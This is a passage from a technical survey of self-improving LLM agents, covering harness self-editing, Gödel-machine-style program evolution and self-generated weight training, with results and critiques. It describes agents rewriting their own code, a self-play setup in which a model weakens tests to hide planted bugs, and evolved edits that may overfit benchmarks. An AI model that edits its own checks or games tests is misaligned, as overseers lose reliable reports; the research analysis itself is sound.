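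Xiao and colleagues first tested this steering on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a fresh harness for every task. PILOT solved 71.9% of tasks with the model GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6, while Pi, the single-agent harness it extends, solved 65.7% and 66.9%. The researchers then read the successful trajectories to find those in which a correction had made a difference. These made up 10.6% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2.6 but only 2.3% with GLM-5.1, or about 3 of 128. Since PILOT had 11 more successes than Pi with GLM-5.1, most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps the division of labour or chance.

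The supervisor can also save procedures and warnings as skills and memory, which later workers load. To test this, Xiao and colleagues ran the whole benchmark about 20 times, carrying the saved material forward. PILOT's best pass rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. Average output per task fell by 42.9% with GLM-5.1, from 28,500 to 16,300 tokens, and by 47.4% with Kimi-K2.6, from 41,900 to 22,100.

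The accuracy gains are probably overstated. They compare the first sweep with the best later one, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. If an unchanged agent's scores varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 would beat the average by more than 5 points. The token figures don't have this problem because they are averages over several sweeps. But every sweep used the same 89 tasks, so a saved skill could contain the solution to a task the agent was about to repeat. That would raise the score and save tokens without making the agent better at new tasks.

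Pi and OpenCode, another coding harness, had the same opportunity to repeat tasks and save skills. With GLM-5.1, their best scores rose by 2.3 and 7.9 points, respectively. PILOT therefore seems to save more useful material, even if 14.6 points overstates its value.

The agents wrote their skills without access to the benchmark's verdicts, but after each sweep Xiao and colleagues used those verdicts to keep only the updates from runs that had passed. A deployed agent rarely has such a filter.

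### What can change and how to judge it

Between them, these systems can change almost everything in a harness while the agent is working, but the mechanism that produces the changes stays fixed. Live-SWE-agent cannot edit the reminder that prompts it to make tools, TTHE does not rewrite its judge, and PILOT keeps its division between supervisor and worker. None of the three changes the model's weights, so the model's ability limits both the edits it can propose and how well it can judge them.

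That judgement matters because many edits are bad. *Scale and Selection* (2026) studied an agent that controls a robot through a visual interface. In one experiment, the system accepted every proposed edit to the harness. When it based each edit on 20 attempts, the success rate fell from 40% to 15% within 20 rounds. With five attempts per edit, the rate fell to zero. When another version tested each proposal on 100 attempts, 22 of 30 proposals did no better than the existing harness.

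Before deployment, developers can test an agent's edits to itself on tasks with known answers and reject the harmful ones. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts an edit only if the agent's benchmark results do not get worse. At runtime, there is usually no known answer to check an edit against, because finding the answer is the agent's job.

In one BIRD run, TTHE produced better harnesses than the ones its judge chose. The chosen harnesses answered 25 of 50 questions correctly. Always choosing the best of the three final branches would have raised the total to 32, and including versions from earlier rounds would have raised it to 35. In some cases the judge chose queries that ran without errors but returned extra columns or the wrong level of detail.

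Nie and colleagues analyse the problem for edits that act only when a check detects possible trouble. Let m be the share of tasks that trigger the check, and π the share of those on which the original answer was wrong. The edit corrects a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction u of the right ones. If it leaves all other tasks alone, accuracy changes by

Δ = m[πr − (1 − π)u].

Suppose a new rule makes the agent try again whenever a database query returns nothing, which happens on 20 tasks out of 100. The retry corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. If 15 of the 20 answers were wrong before the retry, the rule corrects six and spoils one, for a net gain of five. If only 5 were wrong, because an empty result was often the right answer, it corrects two and spoils three, for a net loss of one. The agent observes 20 empty results and 20 retries in both cases.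 To know whether the rule helps, it would need to know how many of the 20 answers were wrong, which requires knowing which ones were right.

Some checks are safer. If every correct program must pass a public test, a program that fails it is wrong, so replacing it cannot lower the score. A replacement that passes the test may still be wrong in some other way.

Coding agents often write their own tests, but these are much less reliable. Guo and colleagues used three specialised systems to write tests that reproduced 100 reported bugs. Depending on the system, between 30 and 58 of the tests still failed after the correct fix. Good tests could also mislead an agent. In one case, Django displayed Chinese characters as codes in both an editable form and a read-only page. The generated test covered only the form, so the agent fixed the form, passed the test and submitted an incomplete patch. If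 an agent kept a new tool or rule because that test passed, it would be learning from an incomplete fix.

Using another model as a judge doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) found that a model judge measured improvement poorly when it was about as capable as the learner. TTHE uses the same model as judge and learner. The paper instead explores occasional corrections from a stronger model, which stands in for the human experts who review difficult cases in security work.

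Known answers on some tasks would still leave the question of what an edit does to the others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition for accepting an edit. Let Z be the agent's current failure rate, L the edit's contribution to overall performance from tasks that the agent now fails, and δ the largest average change, up or down, on tasks that it now completes. Then

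overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time, and an edit raises its success rate on those failures by 10 points. This adds 4 points to its overall success rate. If performance on the other 60% could fall by as much as 5 points on average, the edit could lose 3 points overall, so a net gain of at least 1 point is guaranteed. If it could fall by 7 points, the loss could reach 4.2 points, and a net gain is no longer guaranteed. An agent that examines only its failures can estimate the benefit but not the possible loss. To estimate both, it needs reliable scores on a representative sample of its users' tasks, and new reference data each time it adopts an edit.

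## Evolving an agent's program before deployment

Program evolution uses tasks with known answers to search for a better harness before deployment. The search tests an agent, diagnoses a failure, edits the agent's code, stores the new version in an archive, and chooses which stored version to edit next.

Several of these systems are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can produce such a proof for an LLM agent. A new testing tool, for example, might help on one project and confuse the model on another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the proofs with benchmark tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

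### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search begins with a single agent that has only two basic tools. After the agent is tested, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the agent's code and the record of one failed task, along with the hidden tests and their results. It must propose one improvement that would help on any project, written in the form of a bug report about the agent. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then makes the requested change to its own code.

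The new agent joins the archive if it can still run and edit code. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new agents passed this check. A low score does not disqualify an agent, because a change that achieves little at first may make a later improvement possible.

To choose the next parent, the system gives each agent in the archive a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(q − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here q is the share of tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of working agents already made from it. The weight rises steeply as q passes 50% and falls with every child. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. With three agents, the rule might work out like this:

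| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent B is the most likely parent because the search has not yet tried any edits to it, even though A has a higher score. Even C has a chance, since only an agent with a perfect score is ineligible.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. It could view part of a file and replace a particular string, while the starting agent had to handle whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. A separate search on Polyglot raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on a 50-task sample, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop in the gain is normal when a search picks the agent with the best of many noisy scores.

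Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search got almost nowhere because a bad edit handicapped every version after it. Always editing the best agent reduced the gain by about a third. Two of the versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, and a search that always edits the leader would have abandoned that line. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so gaps of 8 points or more are probably real if the other versions of the system are about as stable.

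### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine assumes that a good agent makes a good parent, but an edit might bring a quick gain and leave the code so tangled that later edits break it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead evaluates a potential parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, called clade-level metaproductivity, as a way to approximate the Gödel machine.

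The system pools all the test results in a clade. Liu and colleagues, whose Mendel Gödel Machine inherits the method, write the selection rule as a random draw for each agent from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures)).

Each agent gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent with the highest number wins. An agent's numbers tend to fall near its success rate and cluster more tightly as test results accumulate, to a degree set by the constant κ. With κ = 1, a record of 3 successes in 4 tests gives numbers that average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18. A record of 30 in 40 gives an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.07. With no tests, every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so an untested agent sometimes wins. An agent with a long record of failure almost never does.

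Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its two children together solved 3 of 20. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its two children together solved 15 of 20. The Darwin machine would be 2.7 times as likely to choose A, because its choice depends on each agent's own score and number of children, and both agents have two children. The Huxley machine adds the children's results to each agent's own, which gives 9 successes in 30 for A and 19 in 30 for B, so it almost always chooses B.

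Pooling can make a branch with one excellent agent and several poor ones look mediocre. The system partly corrects for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the pool. It runs one agent on one task at a time, rather than giving every agent the same set of tests, and chooses which agent to test with the same kind of draw, based on each agent's own results.

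Another rule determines when the system stops testing and edits an agent to make a new one. It does this whenever N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, for example, 200 tests would allow about 24 agents.

The method has some theoretical support. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem from the Huxley paper that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true metaproductivity of every clade would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. In practice, a search can only estimate metaproductivity, often from a few dozen tests.

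### Three kinds of evidence for an edit

The Mendel Gödel Machine, published by Liu and colleagues in August 2026, keeps the Huxley machine's search rules but changes what the agent sees before it edits itself. The two earlier systems start each edit from one failed attempt at one task, and use the many other attempts in the archive only to choose parents. The Mendel machine also uses those other attempts for diagnosis.

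Suppose an agent fails a JavaScript exercise because its program's error message differs from the one that the tests expect. The Mendel machine can respond with any of three kinds of edit:

- A clonal mutation starts from this failure alone. The model may conclude that the agent should read the tests more carefully, but it could also blame the editing tool or a poor grasp of JavaScript.
- A reaction-norm mutation adds the same agent's attempt at a different task, preferably another failure. If the agent also failed a Rust exercise because it invented a method name, JavaScript is probably not the problem, and careless reading of the tests becomes a better explanation.
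- Cross-lineage hybridisation adds another lineage's attempt at the same task. If that agent opened the test file first and succeeded, the model can build the same habit into the agent that failed.

In hybridisation, the model reads the record of the other agent's attempt and writes its own change instead of copying that agent's code. If both agents failed, the system edits the one from the more successful lineage and uses the other for comparison.

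When all three kinds of edit are possible, the system chooses a clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time. Early in a search, there may be no attempts to compare, so the system uses clonal mutation. The comparisons require no extra tests because the attempts are already in the archive.

Liu and colleagues also designed a way to test agents more often on tasks that other agents had failed, which would give the lineages more tasks in common. But in the experiments they gave those tasks a weight of 1.0, the same as any other task, so this feature did not affect the results.

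### How a second failure narrows the diagnosis

A simple model shows why the comparisons might help. Liu and colleagues imagine a harness with L features, each of which is either correct or defective. Every task depends on k of them, and the agent fails if any of those k is defective. The editor cannot see the defects. It draws up a list of candidates, picks one at random and, if that one is defective, repairs it with probability s. The chance of a successful repair is therefore

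p = s × (defective candidates / all candidates).

Suppose L = 100, k = 5 and s = 1, and only one of the features needed for the failed task is defective. A single failure leaves five candidates, so the chance of picking the defective one is 0.20.

Now suppose the agent fails another task because of the same defect. The defect must be among the features that both tasks need. Each task also needs four others, drawn from the remaining 99, and on average the two sets of four overlap by 4 × 4/99, or about 0.16 features. The expected number of candidates is

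1 + (k − 1)²/(L − 1) = 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16.

The chance of picking the defect is then at least 1/1.16, or about 0.86. In about 85% of cases, the defect is the only feature the two tasks share, so no guess is needed.

The gain from hybridisation depends on how many innocent features the comparison rules out. If comparison with another agent's successful attempt rules out two of the four, three candidates remain and the chance rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If it rules out none, the chance stays at 0.20. The derivation assumes that the comparison rules out at least one, so it doesn't show how often a real comparison would do so.

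Liu and colleagues state four assumptions behind these results: failures come from a small number of defects; the two failures in a reaction-norm mutation share a cause; the other agent's attempt in a hybridisation is informative; and the editor can use the evidence.

The shared cause is the most doubtful of these. If 20 of the 100 features were defective, two random failures would have a defect in common only about 11% of the time. The system compares two failures where possible without first checking that they are related, so a model may find a pattern that isn't there. But real defects are probably less evenly spread than this estimate assumes. A habit such as not reading the tests could spoil nearly every task, so failures may share a cause more often than 11% of the time.

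In simulations, Liu and colleagues set the advantage of comparative edits by hand, giving them up to twice the repair probability of a clonal mutation. The Mendel machine beat the Huxley machine whenever comparative edits had an advantage and matched it when they had none. These results confirm that better diagnoses would speed up the search, but they don't show that comparisons produce better diagnoses.

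### Results with 200 tests and 24 edits

Liu and colleagues compared the two systems in practice by giving each the same starting agent, open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and budget of 24 edits and 200 tests, where a test is one agent attempting one task. They also ran the Mendel machine on Polyglot, removing each of its new kinds of edit in turn. All scores are for the 60-task samples.

| Version | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
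|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| Huxley machine | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Mendel machine | 93.2% | 78.3% |
| Mendel without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7% | not tested |
| Mendel without hybridisation | 74.6% | not tested |

The Polyglot result is much stronger than the other one. With the duplicate exercise counted once, the Mendel machine's agent solved 55 of 59 tasks and the Huxley machine's solved 46. Randomness in the final tests would rarely produce a gap of nine tasks. The Mendel agent also solved 210 of the full benchmark's 225 exercises (93.3%), so its score did not drop on the larger set as the Darwin machine's had. It also improved on two benchmarks that were not used to evolve it.

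The winning agent differed from the starting one by three edits. A hybridisation added an instruction to read the tests and existing code before writing anything. A reaction-norm mutation then made the agent list the exact names, inputs and error messages that its program had to match, and check its work against the list. Another made it run the tests and repair its program up to five times. How much that last change helps depends on how closely the tests the agent can run resemble the scoring tests. Liu and colleagues say that the agents had no access to private tests or their results during evolution.

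The ablations are harder to explain. The Huxley machine, which has neither hybridisation nor reaction-norm mutation, solved 46 tasks. The search with only hybridisation solved 47, and the one with only reaction-norm mutation solved 44, yet using both solved nine more than the Huxley machine. The two may work well together, with one discovering good habits and the other spreading them. But the scores may also reflect luck in the individual searches, which Liu and colleagues could not repeat many times because of the cost.

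Luck could also affect which agent the search finally chooses. With 200 tests for 24 agents, each agent takes only about eight on average. The Mendel machine's choice had passed about 32 of 35 tests, which is fairly solid evidence. The Huxley machine's choice had passed 10 of 14, and its archive may have held a better agent that had taken too few tests to stand out.

Chance could account for the Mendel machine's gain of six tasks over the starting agent on SWE-bench Verified, and for its smaller lead over the Huxley machine. Some of the evolved code is also specific to one project, Sphinx. It searches for a function call that appears in the tests of Sphinx's autodoc feature, which builds documentation from source code, and can recommend a change to a particular Sphinx method. Because so many of the sample's tasks come from Sphinx, this could raise the score without making the agent better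 at other projects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the focus on autodoc but see a more general strategy behind it, tracing a failing test to the relevant code before editing. Another part of the same edit is clearly more general. It removes changes to files that seem unrelated to the bug report and that the agent never opened.

### A larger model with weaker results

A model built for coding might improve itself faster, since the agent edits code. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, compared with 35 billion for Qwen3.6. The starting agent solved 33.3% of tasks in the SWE-bench Verified sample. The Huxley machine raised this to 40.0% and the Mendel machine to 41.7%, a difference of one task between the two.

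Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder-Next's low scores to weaker reasoning, which would make it worse at diagnosing failures. But the experiment can't separate poor reasoning from poor coding, because Qwen3-Coder-Next trails Qwen3.6 on benchmarks of both. It scores 11.5 points lower on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, for example, and 21.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The Mendel machine also improved almost as much with Qwen3-Coder-Next, gaining five tasks compared with six with Qwen3.6, and most of the gap in final scores was there at the start.

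For the Qwen3.6 result, the paper's appendix text gives the Mendel machine's final score as 61.7%, but its results tables give 78.3%. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since it would mean that evolution made the starting agent worse.

### Do the systems get better at improving themselves?

The Darwin machine's agents edit their own code, so evolution might also make them better at editing, and there is some evidence that it does. The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when evolved agents made the edits, compared with 19 when the starting agent made them all. Most of the gain therefore didn't require better editing, but some of it apparently did.

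This may be specific to coding, where the benchmark measures the same skill the agent needs to edit itself. Getting better at reviewing papers would not make an agent better at rewriting its own program. The Darwin machine's procedure for deciding what to improve also stays fixed, however much the agent changes. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that most self-improving agents have this limitation, because they depend on learning loops that people designed and the agents cannot change.

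*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that edits code. Although the editing part can rewrite itself, the main experiments used fixed rules for testing agents and choosing which ones to modify next. The researchers ran each version five times and reported the median result.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin machine's agents. But when predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, hyperagents reached 71% accuracy, while the original Darwin machine stayed at 0% because its diagnosis step is specific to coding. After researchers adapted that step by hand, the Darwin machine reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' result. Hyperagents had thus done on their own roughly what the researchers had to do for the Darwin machine.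 When the researchers froze the part of the hyperagent that makes edits, the median hyperagent also stayed at 0%.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then directly measured how well an editing part improves agents. They froze the editing part, let it produce 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, and recorded how far the best one surpassed the starting agent. The task was to grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The original editing part achieved a median gain of 0 points, while one that had evolved on paper review and robotics achieved 63. Most of this gain came from the editing part itself, which still achieved 62 points without the evolved task-performing part.

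The evolved editing part had created a log of scores and a memory for lessons from earlier edits. In one note, it wrote that version 55 had judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. In a later note, it wrote that an edit had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

The 63-point gain overstates the improvement. The starting agents scored 0% because they did not put their answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing a simple fault. Even so, the original editing part usually failed to fix it in 50 attempts. The final score of 63% was also close to the 67% scored by ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader.

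To test whether the advantage would grow, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave hyperagents 200 rounds on the grading task in a longer experiment and let the editing part continue to change. Those that began with the evolved version had a head start, but their final score of 64% was not significantly higher than the 61% reached by those that began from scratch. The researchers point out that gains become harder as scores rise, which could hide a real advantage. Evolution also raised the accuracy of ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked, from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full grading benchmark.

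Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey, likewise finds that some systems across the field have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration. To show acceleration, researchers would need to compare several generations of editing parts, giving each the same starting agent and number of rounds, and find that each generation produces larger gains than the last.

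## Evolving the model through its weights

Program evolution leaves the model unchanged, so a better harness can only draw on abilities the model already has. Weight training changes the model itself, but it normally needs tasks and correct answers prepared by people, which are expensive. Many recent systems therefore have the model produce its own training material. The model writes tasks or answers, the system scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

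### Where the scores come from

The most reliable scores come from a checker outside the model. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one such system, Absolute Zero, in which the model writes small programming tasks and the computer runs each solution to check whether it works.

R-Zero generates mathematics questions but has no external checker for the answers. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes the questions, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) explains that the challenger receives the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which favours questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

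Voting doesn't work for essays or advice, where two good answers may have little in common, so some systems let the model judge its own answers. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) has a frozen copy of the initial model write a marking scheme from a source document and grade the solver's answers against it. This raised scores on open-ended tasks by up to 10.4 points. The main bottleneck was the quality of the marking schemes.

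A frozen judge eventually stops being useful, because the solver learns everything the judge can recognise. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) trains the judge as well, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single go. Early in training, this assumption was usually wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside referee, preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on. The assumption behind a second type of pair, that the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, was right 88% of the time at the start.

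J-Zero levelled off after about three rounds with a frozen judge but improved through all ten with a trained one. Its final score on open-ended tasks was 20.8 with the trained judge, compared with 16.4 with the frozen one. R-Zero peaked after two rounds. However, J-Zero's judge began as an existing reward model, so the method does not strictly start from "zero data".

### A model that plants bugs and repairs them

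Self-play SWE-RL applies the same idea to software, where tests can provide the score. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a model only a collection of real, ready-to-run code repositories. The same model plays two roles under different prompts.

In the first role, the model plants a bug. It explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and removes some code or reverts an old change. It also weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. In a calendar library, it might delete the leap-year rule along with the test for 29 February. The system then checks that the bug makes passing tests fail, that the weakened tests hide at least some of those failures, and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug.

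In the second role, the model sees the damaged code and the missing tests, and must repair the code. Before scoring the repair, the system restores the original test files so the model can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's history so the model can't look up the original code. If a repair fails, the half-repaired code can become a new and often more realistic bug.

The repair role earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

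- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s in between

A bug scores 0.775 when one in eight attempts repairs it and 0.1 when half do, so the ideal bug is hard but possible to repair.

Both rewards update the same weights. Wei and colleagues describe this only as joint reinforcement learning, but the GRPO objective that Chu and colleagues use in J-Zero shows how such an update works. For each token in an attempt, training maximises

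min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD,

averaged over all tokens and attempts. A is the attempt's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight repairs succeed, each success has A = 1.73 and each failure has A = −0.58. The ratio ρ compares the token's probability under the new weights with its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping removes any benefit from moving that ratio too far in one update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

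Self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter coding model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. The self-play model stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written bug reports and tests for the same repositories. It never saw a bug report in ordinary language during self-play, so the gain can't come from practice with the benchmark's format. The comparison covers only one base model, and both versions used the same training settings, which may have suited one better than the other.

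Wei and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Training on repairs alone, with bugs left over from earlier runs, gave a smaller gain than self-play. When they simply asked the model to plant bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes and learned less from repairing them.

The carefully shaped reward made almost no difference. A version that rewarded any valid bug, whatever its difficulty, did nearly as well. Noise probably explains this. If the solver makes eight attempts at a bug that it repairs with probability p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

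1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This peaks at 0.37 when p is about 26%, but is still about 0.24 at 15% and 0.25 at 40%. Because the curve is so flat, the model can learn very little from a single noisy value about how to plant a better bug.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Weight training usually happens before deployment, but it can also use the very questions that someone wants answered. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each unlabelled test question 64 times and uses the majority answer y* as the label. An answer y gets a reward of 1 if it matches y* and 0 if it doesn't, and training maximises the expected reward E[r(y, y*)].

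Suppose a question asks how many leap years there were between 1890 and 1910. The correct answer is four, because 1900 was not a leap year. A model that often forgets the century rule might give these eight answers:

| Answer | Times given | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 6 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes the wrong answer, "five", more likely and the correct answer, "four", less likely. If each round of training doubled the odds of the winning answer, "five" would rise from 50% of answers to 67% and then 80%, while "four" would fall from 38% to 25% and then 15%.

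Taking more samples would not help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to small samples from errors in the model's true majority, and notes that the second kind generally can't be detected without outside supervision. Tools can supply some of that supervision, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using them to check the vote. Here, a short program that listed the leap years would give the correct answer.

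Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority often does less harm than this, because a weak model's wrong answers to hard questions tend to be scattered. If two of eight answers agree on a wrong number and the other six are all different and wrong, the two are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get zero. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

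That 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model began with an accuracy of 12.9%, and a rule that never rewarded any answer would have been right about 87% of the time. The model learns to repeat the few answers that receive positive rewards, and whenever the vote is wrong, all of those rewards go to a wrong answer.

The same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nevertheless improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its progress on MATH-500 closely matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

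The model may have improved partly by learning to finish or present its answers, rather than by getting better at mathematics. Before training, a smaller version solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones, which suggests that it struggled with more than the mathematics. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71% of them, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

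Longer training is risky. He and colleagues tested a range of rewards based on the model's own votes or confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. They show that such rewards make the model favour its existing answers more strongly, which helps only when those answers are usually right. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), earlier work found training stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Because all the questions share the same weights, an update for one also shifts the answers to others, and in extreme cases a model ends up giving the same answer to everything. He and colleagues found that small sets avoided collapse even when the majority answer to every question was wrong at the start, so the safest use of the method is a short run on a small batch of questions.

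### Training on one open problem

TTT-Discover narrows the training set to a single problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applies it to problems where a program can score solutions, such as speeding up GPU code. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, the program scores them, and the weights change. At the end, the researchers keep the best solution and no longer need the model.

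Since only the best solution matters, the method does not try to raise the average reward. For attempts a with reward R(a), it maximises

log E[exp(βR(a))],

where a larger β gives more influence to the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Measured against the average, the last two both count as successes, by 0.025 and 0.125. With β = 10, the new objective gives the four attempts weights of −0.67, −0.67, −0.10 and +1.44, before a penalty for drifting from the original model. Only the best one becomes more likely.

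The system also keeps an archive of solutions, much as program evolution keeps an archive of agents, and most attempts start from an archived solution. It rates each solution by the best result it has led to, plus a bonus for solutions the system has rarely started from.

With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the method improved the best known upper bound in Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a number theory question from 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a version of TriMul, an operation used in predicting protein structures, that ran faster than any human entry in a programming competition. It failed to beat the best earlier results on some problems. For TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested training and the archive separately. The table shows the running time, in microseconds, of the best code for the same number of attempts. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

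| | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Weights frozen | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Training with the archive cut the time by 42%, but training without it achieved almost nothing. These results come from single runs on one problem, though the differences are large.

The method needs a score that can improve gradually, so it is unsuited to problems graded only pass or fail. A run also costs about $500. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by training a small model to suggest changes while a large frozen model writes the code. On a shape-packing puzzle, this cost about 58% less than training the large model and scored 83.2, compared with 83.7 for the large model.

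### Learning from a stream of tasks

*Learning While Acting* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) presents LifeSkill, which trains an agent as it works through a series of tasks. LifeSkill uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one to perform tasks and one to write skills. Each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original model stays frozen.

When the agent fails a task, the second copy reads the trajectory and proposes several skills. The agent retries the task several times with each skill, and the skill's reward is the share of retries that succeed. This trains the second copy to write skills that work. The first copy then trains on the successful retries, but with the skill removed from the prompt, so that it learns to act as though it had read the skill. Its loss is

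−(1/|B|) Σ r log π_θ(τ | q),

where B is the set of retries, q is the task, τ is the trajectory, and r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Failed attempts therefore drop out.

In one example, the agent had to find years when a library had more than five but fewer than ten books of a certain type. It wrote a database query for counts between 5 and 9, which wrongly included 5. It retried with the skill's instruction to translate "exceeds" and "fewer than" into strict inequalities, and succeeded.

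Mao and colleagues tested the system on LifelongAgentBench, which has database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. The three memory methods below add four past experiences to the prompt without changing the weights.

| Method | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or training | 16% | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| ReasoningBank | 25% | 45% | 30% | 33% |
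| Agent Workflow Memory | 20% | 56% | 33% | 36% |
| Group Self-Consistency | 63% | 49% | 36% | 49% |
| LifeSkill | 82% | 64% | 32% | 59% |

LifeSkill has the best average but does worse than two of the memory methods on knowledge-graph tasks. Mao and colleagues suggest that the agent learns little from a single pass or fail at the end of such long tasks.

The table doesn't show that weights store skills better than text. Without the step that moves skills into the first copy's weights, LifeSkill still reached 79% on databases and 60% on operating systems, so that step added only three or four points. In this version the first copy apparently learned nothing, so the jump from 16% to 79% probably came from retrying failed tasks with a good skill in the prompt. The paper does not state whether a successful retry counts towards the score. If it does, LifeSkill also had an advantage over any memory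 method that got only one attempt. The gain also depends on the base model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 74% of the database tasks unaided and 83% with LifeSkill.

### What weights can hold

Weights can store a behavior without taking up space in the prompt. LifeSkill needs no stored examples for its first attempt at a task, whereas the memory methods must send theirs to the model every time. The shorter answers after TTRL are another such behavior, since they appeared without any instruction to be brief.

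Training can also use far more experience than fits in a model's context window. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that an attempt in TTT-Discover averages 16,000 tokens, so a full run of 25,600 attempts produces about 410 million. The model's context window holds 32,768 tokens, or about two attempts. A harness therefore has to select or summarise attempts, while training lets every attempt slightly change the weights. This may be why training helped so much even when the frozen model had its own archive.

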